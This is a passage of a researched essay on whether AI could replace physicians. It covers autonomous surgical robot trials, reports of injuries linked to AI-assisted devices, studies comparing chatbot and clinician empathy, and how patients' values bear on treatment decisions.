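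The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. It was nearly 41% slower than the one surgeon in the comparison, although it moved more smoothly. For that test, the team modified the instruments so that neither the robot nor the surgeon clipped or cut anything. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so they could intervene. People also loaded the clips and changed the instruments, a job nurses usually do.

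The specimens had no circulation and did not breathe. The team used red dye to imitate blood, and the system still performed well, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a torn artery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) later tested SRT-H in a simulator that generates video of what each movement would do. In failed runs, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. The simulator may have caused some of those failures, but a robot can't recover from cutting the wrong tube by trying again.

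### Operations on living animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the company Rosota, went on to use living rabbits to test a system that had learned by imitation. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal, totalling 135 minutes, in four rabbits. A program trained on these recordings then controlled two robotic arms to operate on four other rabbits.

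The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation. In three rabbits, the program grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electric current, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The team had wanted software to recognise the phases, but in the living animals its answers matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the team's earlier simulations, the program completed the approach to the appendix safely in 81% of attempts when it received the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. So the program could carry out the movements, but it needed a surgeon to keep track of the operation.

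The simulations also suggest that a robot can imitate surgeons closely and still operate unsafely. In one series of designs, the version that best matched the surgeons' recorded movements broke the simulator's safety limit in 69% of attempts, compared with 6% for the version that matched them least closely. Small errors can lead a robot into positions that never occurred in the recordings, so a developer can't judge its safety just by checking how well it predicts a surgeon's next movement.

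Holding the camera may be an easier job to hand over than cutting, partly because a bad camera angle, unlike a bad cut, is easy to correct. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software guided the camera through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. It provided a better view than a human assistant did, and the reported workload was lower.

### Why soft tissue is difficult

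*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares surgery to autonomous driving, with the body as the road and the instrument as the car. But the body keeps changing shape during surgery, as breathing shifts the organs and the bowel contracts by itself. Different organs can also look alike, and anatomy varies, so a duct may not be where it was in the last patient.

The surgeon's own actions change the tissue too. To cut tissue cleanly, she pulls it tight, which moves the line she meant to cut along. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) describes this problem in experiments with two robotic arms. Its method checks for signs that a planned movement is becoming unstable, then makes a new plan. It succeeded in only 60% of attempts at handling a needle, the best result of the methods compared.

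A robot that learns from demonstrations needs examples of how to handle rare complications, and a few hundred routine operations may contain no major bleed. Developers can stage a missed grasp and show the robot how to recover, as Kim's team did, but they can't easily stage every complication in a living body. A surgeon who finds an unexpected tumour or can't control bleeding through keyhole incisions may have to abandon the original plan and open the abdomen. None of these experiments tested whether a robot could make that decision.

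### Breathing tubes and bleeding

Emergencies combine these difficulties and leave less time to solve them. A clinician places a breathing tube by passing it between the vocal cords into the windpipe. A robot with a good view of the cords might eventually do this well, since the target is small and the route is short. But vomit, blood or swelling may hide the cords, and the patient can't go without oxygen for long. If the tube won't pass, the clinician may need to go back to giving oxygen by mask or cut an airway in the neck.

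Severe bleeding is probably harder for a robot. Blood covers the camera and hides where it is coming from, and a surgeon may have to press on the wound before she can see what is damaged. STAR's markers would be little use if blood covered them. The bowel, gallbladder and appendix operations described above were all planned, so they provide almost no evidence about how a robot would handle a haemorrhage.

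An automatic defibrillator can act alone in an emergency because it only has to read one signal and choose whether to give a shock. For a blocked heart artery, the nearest equivalent on Lee and colleagues' list is CorPath GRX, which a cardiologist steers through blood vessels with a joystick from a separate workspace. It can make some movements automatically. Remote control might help emergency patients sooner than autonomy would, if it let a specialist treat someone in a hospital without one. Staff would still have to be there in case the connection or the robot failed.

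### Reports of injuries

The best-known safety concerns involve software that guides a surgeon, not a robot that operates alone. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a syndicated Reuters investigation, describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. During TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

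The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI injured anyone. The reports are unconfirmed, several may describe the same event, and the totals don't account for how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent, which sold the system, denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

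If the patients' account is right, having a surgeon in control was not enough to protect them. A surgeon working deep inside the sinuses may not be able to see a nearby artery, and then depends on the screen to know where the instrument is.

Recalls provide firmer evidence, but about AI devices in general. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters. Early recalls suggest that some products reached hospitals before their makers had found important defects, though a recall doesn't mean that a patient was harmed or that the AI was at fault. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 surgical robots they reviewed, including all three at level 3.

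### How long will hands protect physicians?

The need for hands is a strong reason to keep surgeons for now, but it applies to only part of medicine. Caring for the man with chest pain requires hands mainly to examine him and carry out his treatment, not to take his history, interpret his tests or choose his drugs. The argument therefore gives little reason to keep a physician who spends the day prescribing and giving advice.

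The person doing the hands-on work also doesn't have to be a physician. Nurses take blood, and clinical officers examined the patients at Penda's clinics in Kenya. A hospital could have a nurse examine a patient while an AI system decided what to look for. Medicine would still need people, but it might need fewer physicians.

Judging by its history, surgery itself will probably change slowly. The FDA cleared the first surgical robot in 1993, and 30 years later 86% of the robots in Lee and colleagues' review were still at level 1. In US hospital data from 2012 to 2019 cited by Yee and colleagues, surgeons did about three-quarters of keyhole abdominal operations with hand-held instruments rather than a robot, though the robotic share may well have grown since.

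Surgical robots' record so far may be a poor guide to the next decade, because robots can now learn from recordings instead of relying on engineers to write out each step. They will probably first take over repetitive tasks in planned operations, such as holding the camera or placing standard clips, while a surgeon watches. Surgeons will likely need to perform emergency operations themselves for much longer. They will also need enough practice to take over when a robot fails.

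Testing will take time as well. US surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even one serious injury per thousand operations would harm 700 people a year. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate was below that, its developers would need about 3,000 operations without such an injury, probably with a surgeon standing by each time.

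## Can a machine give patients empathy?

People who want to keep physicians often cite empathy as well as hands-on work. A 2019 review of technology in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), led by Topol for the government, described empathy and compassion as an essential human skill that AI cannot replicate. Yet Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that chatbots scored higher than clinicians on empathy in 13 of the 15 studies they reviewed. The disagreement is partly about what "empathy" means.

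### Three meanings of empathy

A doctor can recognise what a patient feels, for instance by noticing that he is joking because he is frightened. She can share his fear or feel concern for him. And she can respond in a way that helps, perhaps by slowing down or by telling him that many people ignore chest pain for a day. These abilities often go together, but not always. A con artist recognises feelings very well without any concern for the victim, and a devoted but clumsy doctor may feel a great deal and say the wrong thing.

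Health researchers usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*. That definition doesn't require the clinician to feel anything, so an AI system could meet it. Patients may define empathy more broadly. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, cite research in which laypeople tended to define clinical empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians paid relatively more attention to their own emotions.

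In most studies of AI empathy, people rate a written reply, which measures the reader's impression of the words. The rating gives some evidence of recognition, since a reply that overlooks the patient's fear will probably score badly. It can't show whether anyone felt concern, and it can show whether the reply helped only if the rater is the patient and somebody checks afterwards.

### Doctors and chatbots in writing

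Ayers, Poliak and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They took 195 questions posted on a Reddit medical forum in October 2022, each answered by a volunteer physician, and put the same questions to the version of ChatGPT available at the time of the study. Three health professionals, all co-authors, rated each pair of answers without being told who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

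One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear this, then explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and when to get help. Raters gave the physician an average of 2.33 out of 5 for empathy and the chatbot 4.67. The chatbot's answer was also more thorough, and the raters may have taken some of that thoroughness for kindness.

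Kind answers aren't always the most accurate. For a head injury, the raters scored the physician's list of warning signs higher for quality than the chatbot's answer, but all three preferred the chatbot's. The chatbot told someone who had swallowed a toothpick that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through. The physician thought it had probably only reached the intestines, and said which symptom should send the person to an emergency room. The raters preferred the chatbot's answer here too, and this time they also scored it higher for quality.

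Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies of versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. On average, the chatbot's empathy scores were 0.87 standard deviations higher than the clinicians' (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means its reply would seem more empathetic than a clinician's about 73% of the time. The results varied widely. The largest gap, 2.08, came from replies to patients' complaints, where the human writers were patient relations officers. The smallest gap in ChatGPT's favour, 0.15, came from the only study to use a validated empathy questionnaire.

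Only two of the 15 studies involved clinicians who were replying to their own patients and had access to their records. ChatGPT scored 0.48 standard deviations higher for empathy in one, and dermatologists scored 0.99 higher in the other. These two studies are the closest to ordinary practice, but their results conflict, so they don't establish whether ChatGPT or clinicians reply with more empathy in that setting.

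Newer models also do well on forum questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors gave both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 better empathy ratings than physicians on Reddit, but they more often disagreed that a reply was empathetic when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from Gemini.

### Length, hurry and the choice of raters

In Ayers and colleagues' study, the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full-length answers scored significantly higher on empathy than clinicians' answers. Its brief answers did not, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a difference. A longer reply can address more of what worries the patient, so the effect of length isn't purely a distortion. But a doctor may not have time to write long replies, which a chatbot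 can produce almost instantly.

Ruben and colleagues had trained coders analyse 65 of the original pairs of answers. The chatbot's replies contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of feelings and more praise for seeking help. The replies differed most in how rushed they seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. Ruben and colleagues warn that the physicians were volunteers answering strangers and probably write differently to their own patients.

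People who reply with more care or training come much closer to AI in empathy ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants rated ChatGPT's replies about upsetting events about 0.8 points higher for empathy than replies by undergraduate research assistants. The gap was about 0.2 points in another experiment, which used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality or obtained from trained crisis responders.

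The choice of rater also matters. None of the raters in the 15 studies was the person who had asked the question. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, rheumatologists found ChatGPT's Chinese answers significantly more empathetic than those of human specialists, but patients with lupus did not. For the English answers, the patients found ChatGPT significantly more empathetic and the rheumatologists did not. Raters may also recognise a chatbot's answers even when the author is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on medicines, the evaluators correctly identified at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers.

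There is much less evidence about speech and long-term relationships. The one randomised trial in the review took place at a hospital's outpatient reception desk. Software transcribed patients' speech, a supervised language model helped to answer them, and patients heard the reply as audio. But the raters judged only the written transcript, and the comparison group was reception nurses. No study in the review compared a voice-enabled chatbot with a clinician, although about a quarter of British general practice appointments are by telephone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), which searched for studies up to March 2025, found none that directly assessed long-term trust.

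### The same words with a different label

Patients would normally know, or ought to know, whether a machine is answering them. To test how much this matters, researchers show people the same text and change only the stated author.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether people judge medical advice differently when they believe AI was involved. In two experiments, 2,280 participants read four exchanges on topics such as giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy. All of the advice came from ChatGPT with a physician's edits, but participants were told that it came from a physician, from AI, or from both. In the first experiment, the physician label raised empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the AI label. Advice labelled as coming from both did no better than advice labelled as AI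 alone. People also thought AI-labelled advice was less reliable and were less willing to follow it. Reis and colleagues suggest that the AI label may seem dehumanising, or that people think a machine will ignore what is unique about them.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar penalty across nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which they found more empathetic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. So people seem to mind a machine's reply less when it shows an understanding of their problem than when it professes feelings about it.

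Ruben and colleagues varied both the wording of the answers and their label. Each of 1,454 online participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the words made a difference of about one point, and changing the label about 0.3. When both answers were labelled honestly, the chatbot's still scored higher than the physician's. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also found that readers preferred the AI's replies after learning who had written them. But Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional support in which the advantage disappeared once people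 knew that AI had helped.

People sometimes choose human empathy even though they rate AI replies higher. In three of Wenger and colleagues' experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the replies higher when they had chosen the AI. The preference for humans was fairly mild, and participants were only imagining misfortunes. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, notes that in some studies people still lean towards human empathy when they have to wait for it.

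### Does empathy make patients better?

Howcroft and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of consultations as evidence that empathic care improves patients' satisfaction and quality of life and reduces pain and distress. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that patients who receive empathic care tend to be more trusting and engaged in their care, while a lack of empathy is associated with frustration, avoidance of care and, in some kinds of therapy, worse results. Richter and colleagues say that good communication influences whether patients stick to their treatment.

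Some of these links may run in both directions. A patient who is recovering may see his doctor as kinder, and doctors may find it easier to be warm with patients who follow their advice. Even where a clinician's empathy does cause the benefit, a chatbot's might not. The benefit might come from the words, which a machine can supply, or from a calm voice, an extra ten minutes, or the patient's belief that somebody is looking after him.

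A lead of 0.87 standard deviations in empathy ratings therefore doesn't predict any particular reduction in pain. Howcroft and colleagues call the effect on patients' outcomes uncertain. Researchers could test it better by randomly assigning patients to receive messages from a chatbot or a clinician, then measuring their anxiety and pain and whether they took their tablets. They would also need to count mistakes, because warm wording could make a patient more likely to act on bad advice.

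### Does somebody have to care?

Even if such a trial found that patients did equally well with the chatbot, some people would object that nobody had cared about them. In 2018, before chatbots could write convincing replies, the *BMJ* published a debate on whether machines would replace doctors (summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *BMJ debate explores whether AI will replace physicians*). Jörg Goldhahn of ETH Zurich argued that they would, mainly because of their accuracy, speed and almost unlimited capacity to process data. Vanessa Rampton and Giatgen Spinas replied that computers can't show real concern for a patient, because "they are not people and do not care about anything". They accepted that a sophisticated robot might show empathy as a matter of form, much as a person can be pleasant while emotionally disengaged.

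That concession weakens their case more than they seem to allow, because doctors also sometimes say kind words without feeling them. At the end of a night shift, a cardiologist may warmly tell a man with chest pain that he was right to come in, while thinking mostly about getting some sleep. He feels better, and few people would say she had failed him. If her words can help without any feeling behind them at that moment, the same words from a machine might help too.

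The psychologist Anat Perry offers a better reason to think that concern matters. Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy as a sign of how someone will treat them in future. It works as a sign because it takes effort. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) makes the same case, and adds that the signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated. A cardiologist who sits down with a patient when she could have left will probably also chase a missing test result. A chatbot can produce endless kind sentences with almost no effort, so the patient learns very little from them about what will happen to him next.

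Wenger and colleagues' second experiment gives some support for this. People found replies more empathetic if they thought the responder had made more effort, especially when the responder was human. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so people don't always see machine empathy as effortless.

Perry's argument explains why people value a machine's kindness less, but it doesn't rule out replacing doctors. A hospital could make sure the machine's words reliably predict the care that follows. If a chatbot always checks on a patient when it says it will, and calls a nurse whenever his answers are worrying, he has good reason to rely on it. He might have better reason to rely on it than on a sincere doctor who is too busy to call. He would really be trusting the hospital's arrangements, but patients already do that when their usual doctor is off duty.

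Other critics object on principle. Howcroft and colleagues cite Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather for the view that AI lacks the warmth, nuanced understanding and ability to form deep emotional bonds found between people. Better follow-up wouldn't answer this objection if patients partly want another person to be moved by what is happening to them. Most people would be upset to learn that a program had written a friend's letters of sympathy, even if the letters had comforted them. It seems reasonable to want real sympathy from a doctor too, although many patients may care far more about competence. This is a good reason to let patients choose a person, but a weaker reason to deny a machine to those who are happy with it.

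*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. The therapy example is quite persuasive, but the parent example seems to favour the critics, since a parent's empathy is valuable largely because the parent does care and acts on that care.

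People tend to feel more for those who are close or similar to them, and they get tired. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people, and that this could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. Wenger and colleagues list among AI's advantages that it doesn't avoid or tire of distressing conversations, can reach people anywhere, and gives consistent support. The machine doesn't have to feel anything to offer these advantages, but each system needs testing for bias because, as Ruben and colleagues warn, a model can pick up racial and gender biases from the human writing it learned from.

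### Does simulated concern deceive patients?

An openly labelled chatbot that writes "I'm sorry to hear that" probably deceives few people, because the phrase is almost a formality. Claims to share a feeling are more doubtful, and promises even more so. A doctor who tells a patient that they will get through this together is making a commitment. If a chatbot writes the same sentence and no one at the hospital reads the conversation, the patient may wrongly believe that someone is watching over him.

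Developers could avoid much of this by having chatbots acknowledge a feeling without claiming to share it, for example by saying that many people find a biopsy frightening. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that patients would lose little from this change, because labelling replies as AI-written did the most damage to those that emphasised shared feeling and care.

A more tempting deception is for a doctor to send a chatbot's words under her own name, the combination that received the highest empathy rating in Ruben and colleagues' experiment. They still consider it an ethical imperative to tell patients when a chatbot has helped. Disclosure can make doctors seem less empathetic. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged fictional doctors, and the average empathy rating fell from 4.00 to between 3.72 and 3.82 when the description mentioned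 that the doctor used AI, even if only for administration. That loss is small, and probably smaller than the loss of trust when a patient finds out for himself.

As a compromise, Howcroft and colleagues propose that the clinician write the medical content and the AI improve the tone. The clinician keeps control of the facts, but this automates the part that patients read as a sign of her concern. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who merely suspected that AI had helped with a human's reply found it less empathetic and supportive. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that once people assume AI wrote every message, sincere ones may start to seem hollow too. A doctor who writes a short, clumsy message herself might then get less credit for it than she does today.

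### What the scores say about doctors' time

In a 2026 *JAMA* article, the gynaecologist Canio Martinelli and colleagues interpret the high scores as a criticism of health systems. In a press release carried by ITEdgeNews, Martinelli says that AI's apparent lead on empathy shows how far medicine has drifted from the conditions that make empathy possible, and should not count as a triumph of machines. His co-author Antonio Giordano blames administrative work for pushing clinicians away from the bedside. They want AI to take over that work so that doctors can spend more time with patients.

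There is evidence that physicians are under pressure. Ayers and colleagues cite research showing that electronic messages from patients rose 1.6-fold during the COVID-19 pandemic, that each message added 2.3 minutes of work in the record system, and that 62% of physicians had at least one symptom of burnout. Hurry was also the most obvious flaw in the physicians' replies on Reddit. But those physicians were volunteers, so the forum studies can't show how hospital paperwork affects a doctor's manner. A direct test would be to give the same doctors five minutes with some patients and twenty with others, and ask every patient to rate the doctor's manner.

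The time AI saves may not go to patients. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations became 70% shorter. A clinic could use the spare time to talk to frightened patients or to book more appointments. Until health systems give doctors more time, patients will often have to choose between a chatbot and a hurried doctor, or between a chatbot and no reply until next week. Martinelli's argument is a good reason to improve the doctor's working day, but it doesn't make a chatbot's reply less useful to someone waiting now.

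### Bad news, dying and psychiatric crisis

For many messages to patients, it matters little whether anyone felt concern. Someone who wants to know what a slightly raised potassium level means needs a clear, patient and correct answer. The case for a human is stronger when the conversation itself may be one of the worst moments of the patient's life.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *The Warmth of Medicine*, describe how a doctor should give a bad prognosis. She sits facing the patient and may hold his hand. If his eyes redden or his voice trembles, she slows down and changes her tone. A text chatbot would miss these signs, and a patient in shock may type nothing. A system with a camera and a voice might detect some of them, and nobody has shown that it couldn't learn to pause at the right time. But Yang and Liu point out that comparisons of AI with doctors have not covered serious diagnoses given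 in person, difficult choices over months of treatment, or the end of life. Their article is an argument by two physicians, so it provides no evidence that doctors handle these situations well either. Ruben and colleagues note that clinicians' conversations often lack empathy. A doctor who dreads telling a patient that his cancer has spread might do it better after rehearsing with a chatbot.

Yang and Liu also describe a patient with advanced cancer who wakes from a doze and murmurs, "Why am I still alive?" No information answers that question, and a fluent reply could easily make things worse. It may help instead if somebody stays. According to Perry, a visitor's time means something to the patient because the visitor could have spent it elsewhere, and a machine gives up nothing by remaining in the room. But the visitor doesn't have to be a physician, and a nurse, a chaplain or a daughter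 may do it better, so this is more a reason to keep people at the bedside than to keep doctors there.

In a psychiatric crisis, it can be dangerous for a response to show empathy in one of the three senses but not the others. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers thought AI's written replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, but these readers were third parties judging text and were not at risk themselves. A program can write a compassionate reply and still fail to recognise danger. ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner, for example, disappeared when a suicidal patient's vignette also included normal test results. A crisis worker can notice that a caller has gone quiet, ask where the pills are, and keep him talking until help arrives.

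Still, a chatbot can answer immediately in the middle of the night, and some people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a person. Howcroft and colleagues report that more than 117,000 patients in 31 NHS talking-therapy services have used a digital therapist called Wysa, according to the company's own figures. For someone at risk of suicide, it would be sensible to let a chatbot respond first and bring in a person straight away, without waiting for the patient to ask. This requires staff on duty overnight, which costs far more than the chatbot.

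## Who should weigh a patient's values and answer for the decision?

Suppose a man has an irregular heartbeat, which can cause strokes. A drug would cut his risk of a stroke over the next few years from 10% to 4%, but raise his risk of a major bleed from 2% to 6%. Even if an AI system predicted all four figures exactly, he still wouldn't know whether to take the drug.

Suppose a drug would prevent six strokes and cause four bleeds among 100 similar patients. If one of them thinks a stroke is four times as bad as a bleed, he can count each bleed as 1 and each stroke as 4. The benefit is then 6 × 4 = 24 and the harm is 4 × 1 = 4, so he should take the drug. Another patient, who once watched his brother bleed to death, might think a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke. For him the benefit is 6 × 1 = 6 and the harm is 4 × 2 = 8, so he should refuse it. The two men could agree about every fact and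 still be right to choose differently. A patient should refuse the drug only if he thinks a bleed is more than one and a half times as bad as a stroke.

A physician has no special access to these weights. She may know better than the patient what life is like after a stroke, and telling him may change his mind, but he has to live with the result. So the fact that treatment depends on values favours any person or machine that can find out what the patient cares about and act on it, which doesn't automatically mean the physician.

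### Values built into the software

IBM's Watson for Oncology was a decision support program for cancer doctors. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela describe in *Ethics of medical AI* how it read a patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. Doctors could look up the side effects separately. A patient who would give up a few months to avoid constant vomiting might therefore prefer a lower-ranked treatment.

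In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argued that software with fixed and hidden value judgements could take medicine back towards paternalism, in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient. She wanted "value-flexible" AI instead, which would respond to each patient's goals and help doctors and patients discuss them.

Di Nucci and his co-authors reply that Watson only gave advice, so the oncologist and the patient still made the decision. But they admit that this is clearer in theory than in practice, because Watson's advice included a ranked list of treatments. An oncologist with ten minutes per patient might simply choose the top one. Their reply also doesn't apply to autonomous AI, since no one would review the ranking before treatment.

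Comparing the software with doctors doesn't show whether its recommendations suit the patients either. In a Thai study, Watson agreed with cancer specialists in 83% of cases. A case counted as agreement if the specialists' choice was in Watson's green or amber groups, and some disagreements arose because local doctors preferred non-American guidelines. If the doctors chose treatments mainly for survival and the software ranked them the same way, the two could agree every time and many patients could still get a treatment they would not have chosen.

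A doctor needs to know more than the goal the developers gave the software. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical cancer patient, Alice, who would put up with chemotherapy to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. Even a program trained to maximise years of life, which seems to suit her, could recommend chemotherapy that wouldn't keep her alive until the birth, and she may then have no reason to endure it. Her doctor needs to know how long the program predicts she would live with each treatment, and a bare recommendation doesn't include that.

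The values might also come from whoever pays for the software. According to Physicians Practice (2026), 61% of physicians in an AMA survey were concerned that insurers' use of AI to approve treatments was leading to more refusals. Physicians often argue with insurers, so their opinion doesn't prove that AI increased refusals. But an insurer and a patient could want different things from the same program.

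LLMs have values that perhaps nobody chose. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that, in cases of rare disease, LLMs put distributing resources equally above benefiting the patient when the two conflicted. Another LLM wrote the cases, and no ethicists or specialists answered them for comparison, so the study can't show that the models chose wrongly. Still, many patients would be surprised to learn that an LLM advising them had this priority.

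### Can software ask what a patient wants?

The obvious reply to McDougall is that a program could present the stroke and bleeding figures, prompt the man to compare the two, and do the multiplication. It could also adapt its manner. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes several ways for doctors to share decisions. A doctor might provide the facts and leave the values to the patient, help the patient work out what his values are, or deliberate with him about what to do. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, researchers had GPT-4 imitate different approaches of this kind.

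*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether LLMs change their advice when told what a patient wants. It used two cases drawn from real care notes, one of a patient on chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added a sentence in the patient's voice, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Four models then each gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

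When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A hospital choosing between models would therefore also be choosing the starting point for its patients. When the patient did state a preference, the average rating moved by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible move (the paper also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own index). DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the preference implied, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. Every answer acknowledged the patient's wishes, so a doctor who read only the explanation could not have told that the advice had barely changed.

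The study was very small, and the models rated themselves. A small change isn't always a mistake, because a man with chest discomfort may need the same blood test whatever he thinks about quality of life. Basu also didn't give the cases to physicians, who might have adjusted their advice no better. Making GPT-5.2 score each option against the patient's values raised the number of correct shifts from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance. So the reply to McDougall is right that software can ask patients about their values, but it's unclear how well current models use the answers.

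Asking patients what they value can also influence their answer. Most people have never compared a stroke with a bleed, and they work out what they think during the conversation. Basu cites a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that LLMs could subtly steer patients towards certain values as they do this. The man in the example might want the drug if he hears that it cuts strokes by 60%, and refuse it if he hears that it triples major bleeding, though both are true. A doctor can steer him this way too, but one widely used program could steer millions of people in the same direction.

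Many patients also fear that a machine will treat them as an average case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this worry uniqueness neglect. They found that people who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to accept care from AI. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the AI only advised a human who made the decision.

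The fear makes more sense about values than about prediction, where it is often mistaken. People tend to see themselves as exceptions, but the studies of clinicians and formulas found that treating many patients as exceptions usually lowers accuracy. Values are harder to predict from medical data. A man with an ordinary heart can have an unusual horror of bleeding, and a program that doesn't collect patients' preferences will not account for it.

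### When the patient cannot speak

A patient in a coma can't say how he weighs the risks. If he left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. She survived with a severe brain injury, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on tube feeding. Her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

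Even families who agree are often wrong about what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in hypothetical situations, and surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. Several studies found that physicians did even worse than surrogates, which weakens the case for leaving these decisions to physicians because they understand patients' values.

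Discussing a patient's preferences in advance seems to improve surrogates' accuracy less than one would hope. Shalowitz and colleagues found no gain from explicit discussion, and *I Wish I Knew* reaches much the same conclusion from later research. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate.

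High accuracy can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right more often than the surrogates. Such agreement also shows that values don't make every decision difficult. When nearly everyone would choose the same treatment, a good default is usually enough, provided that people who object can refuse.

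### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

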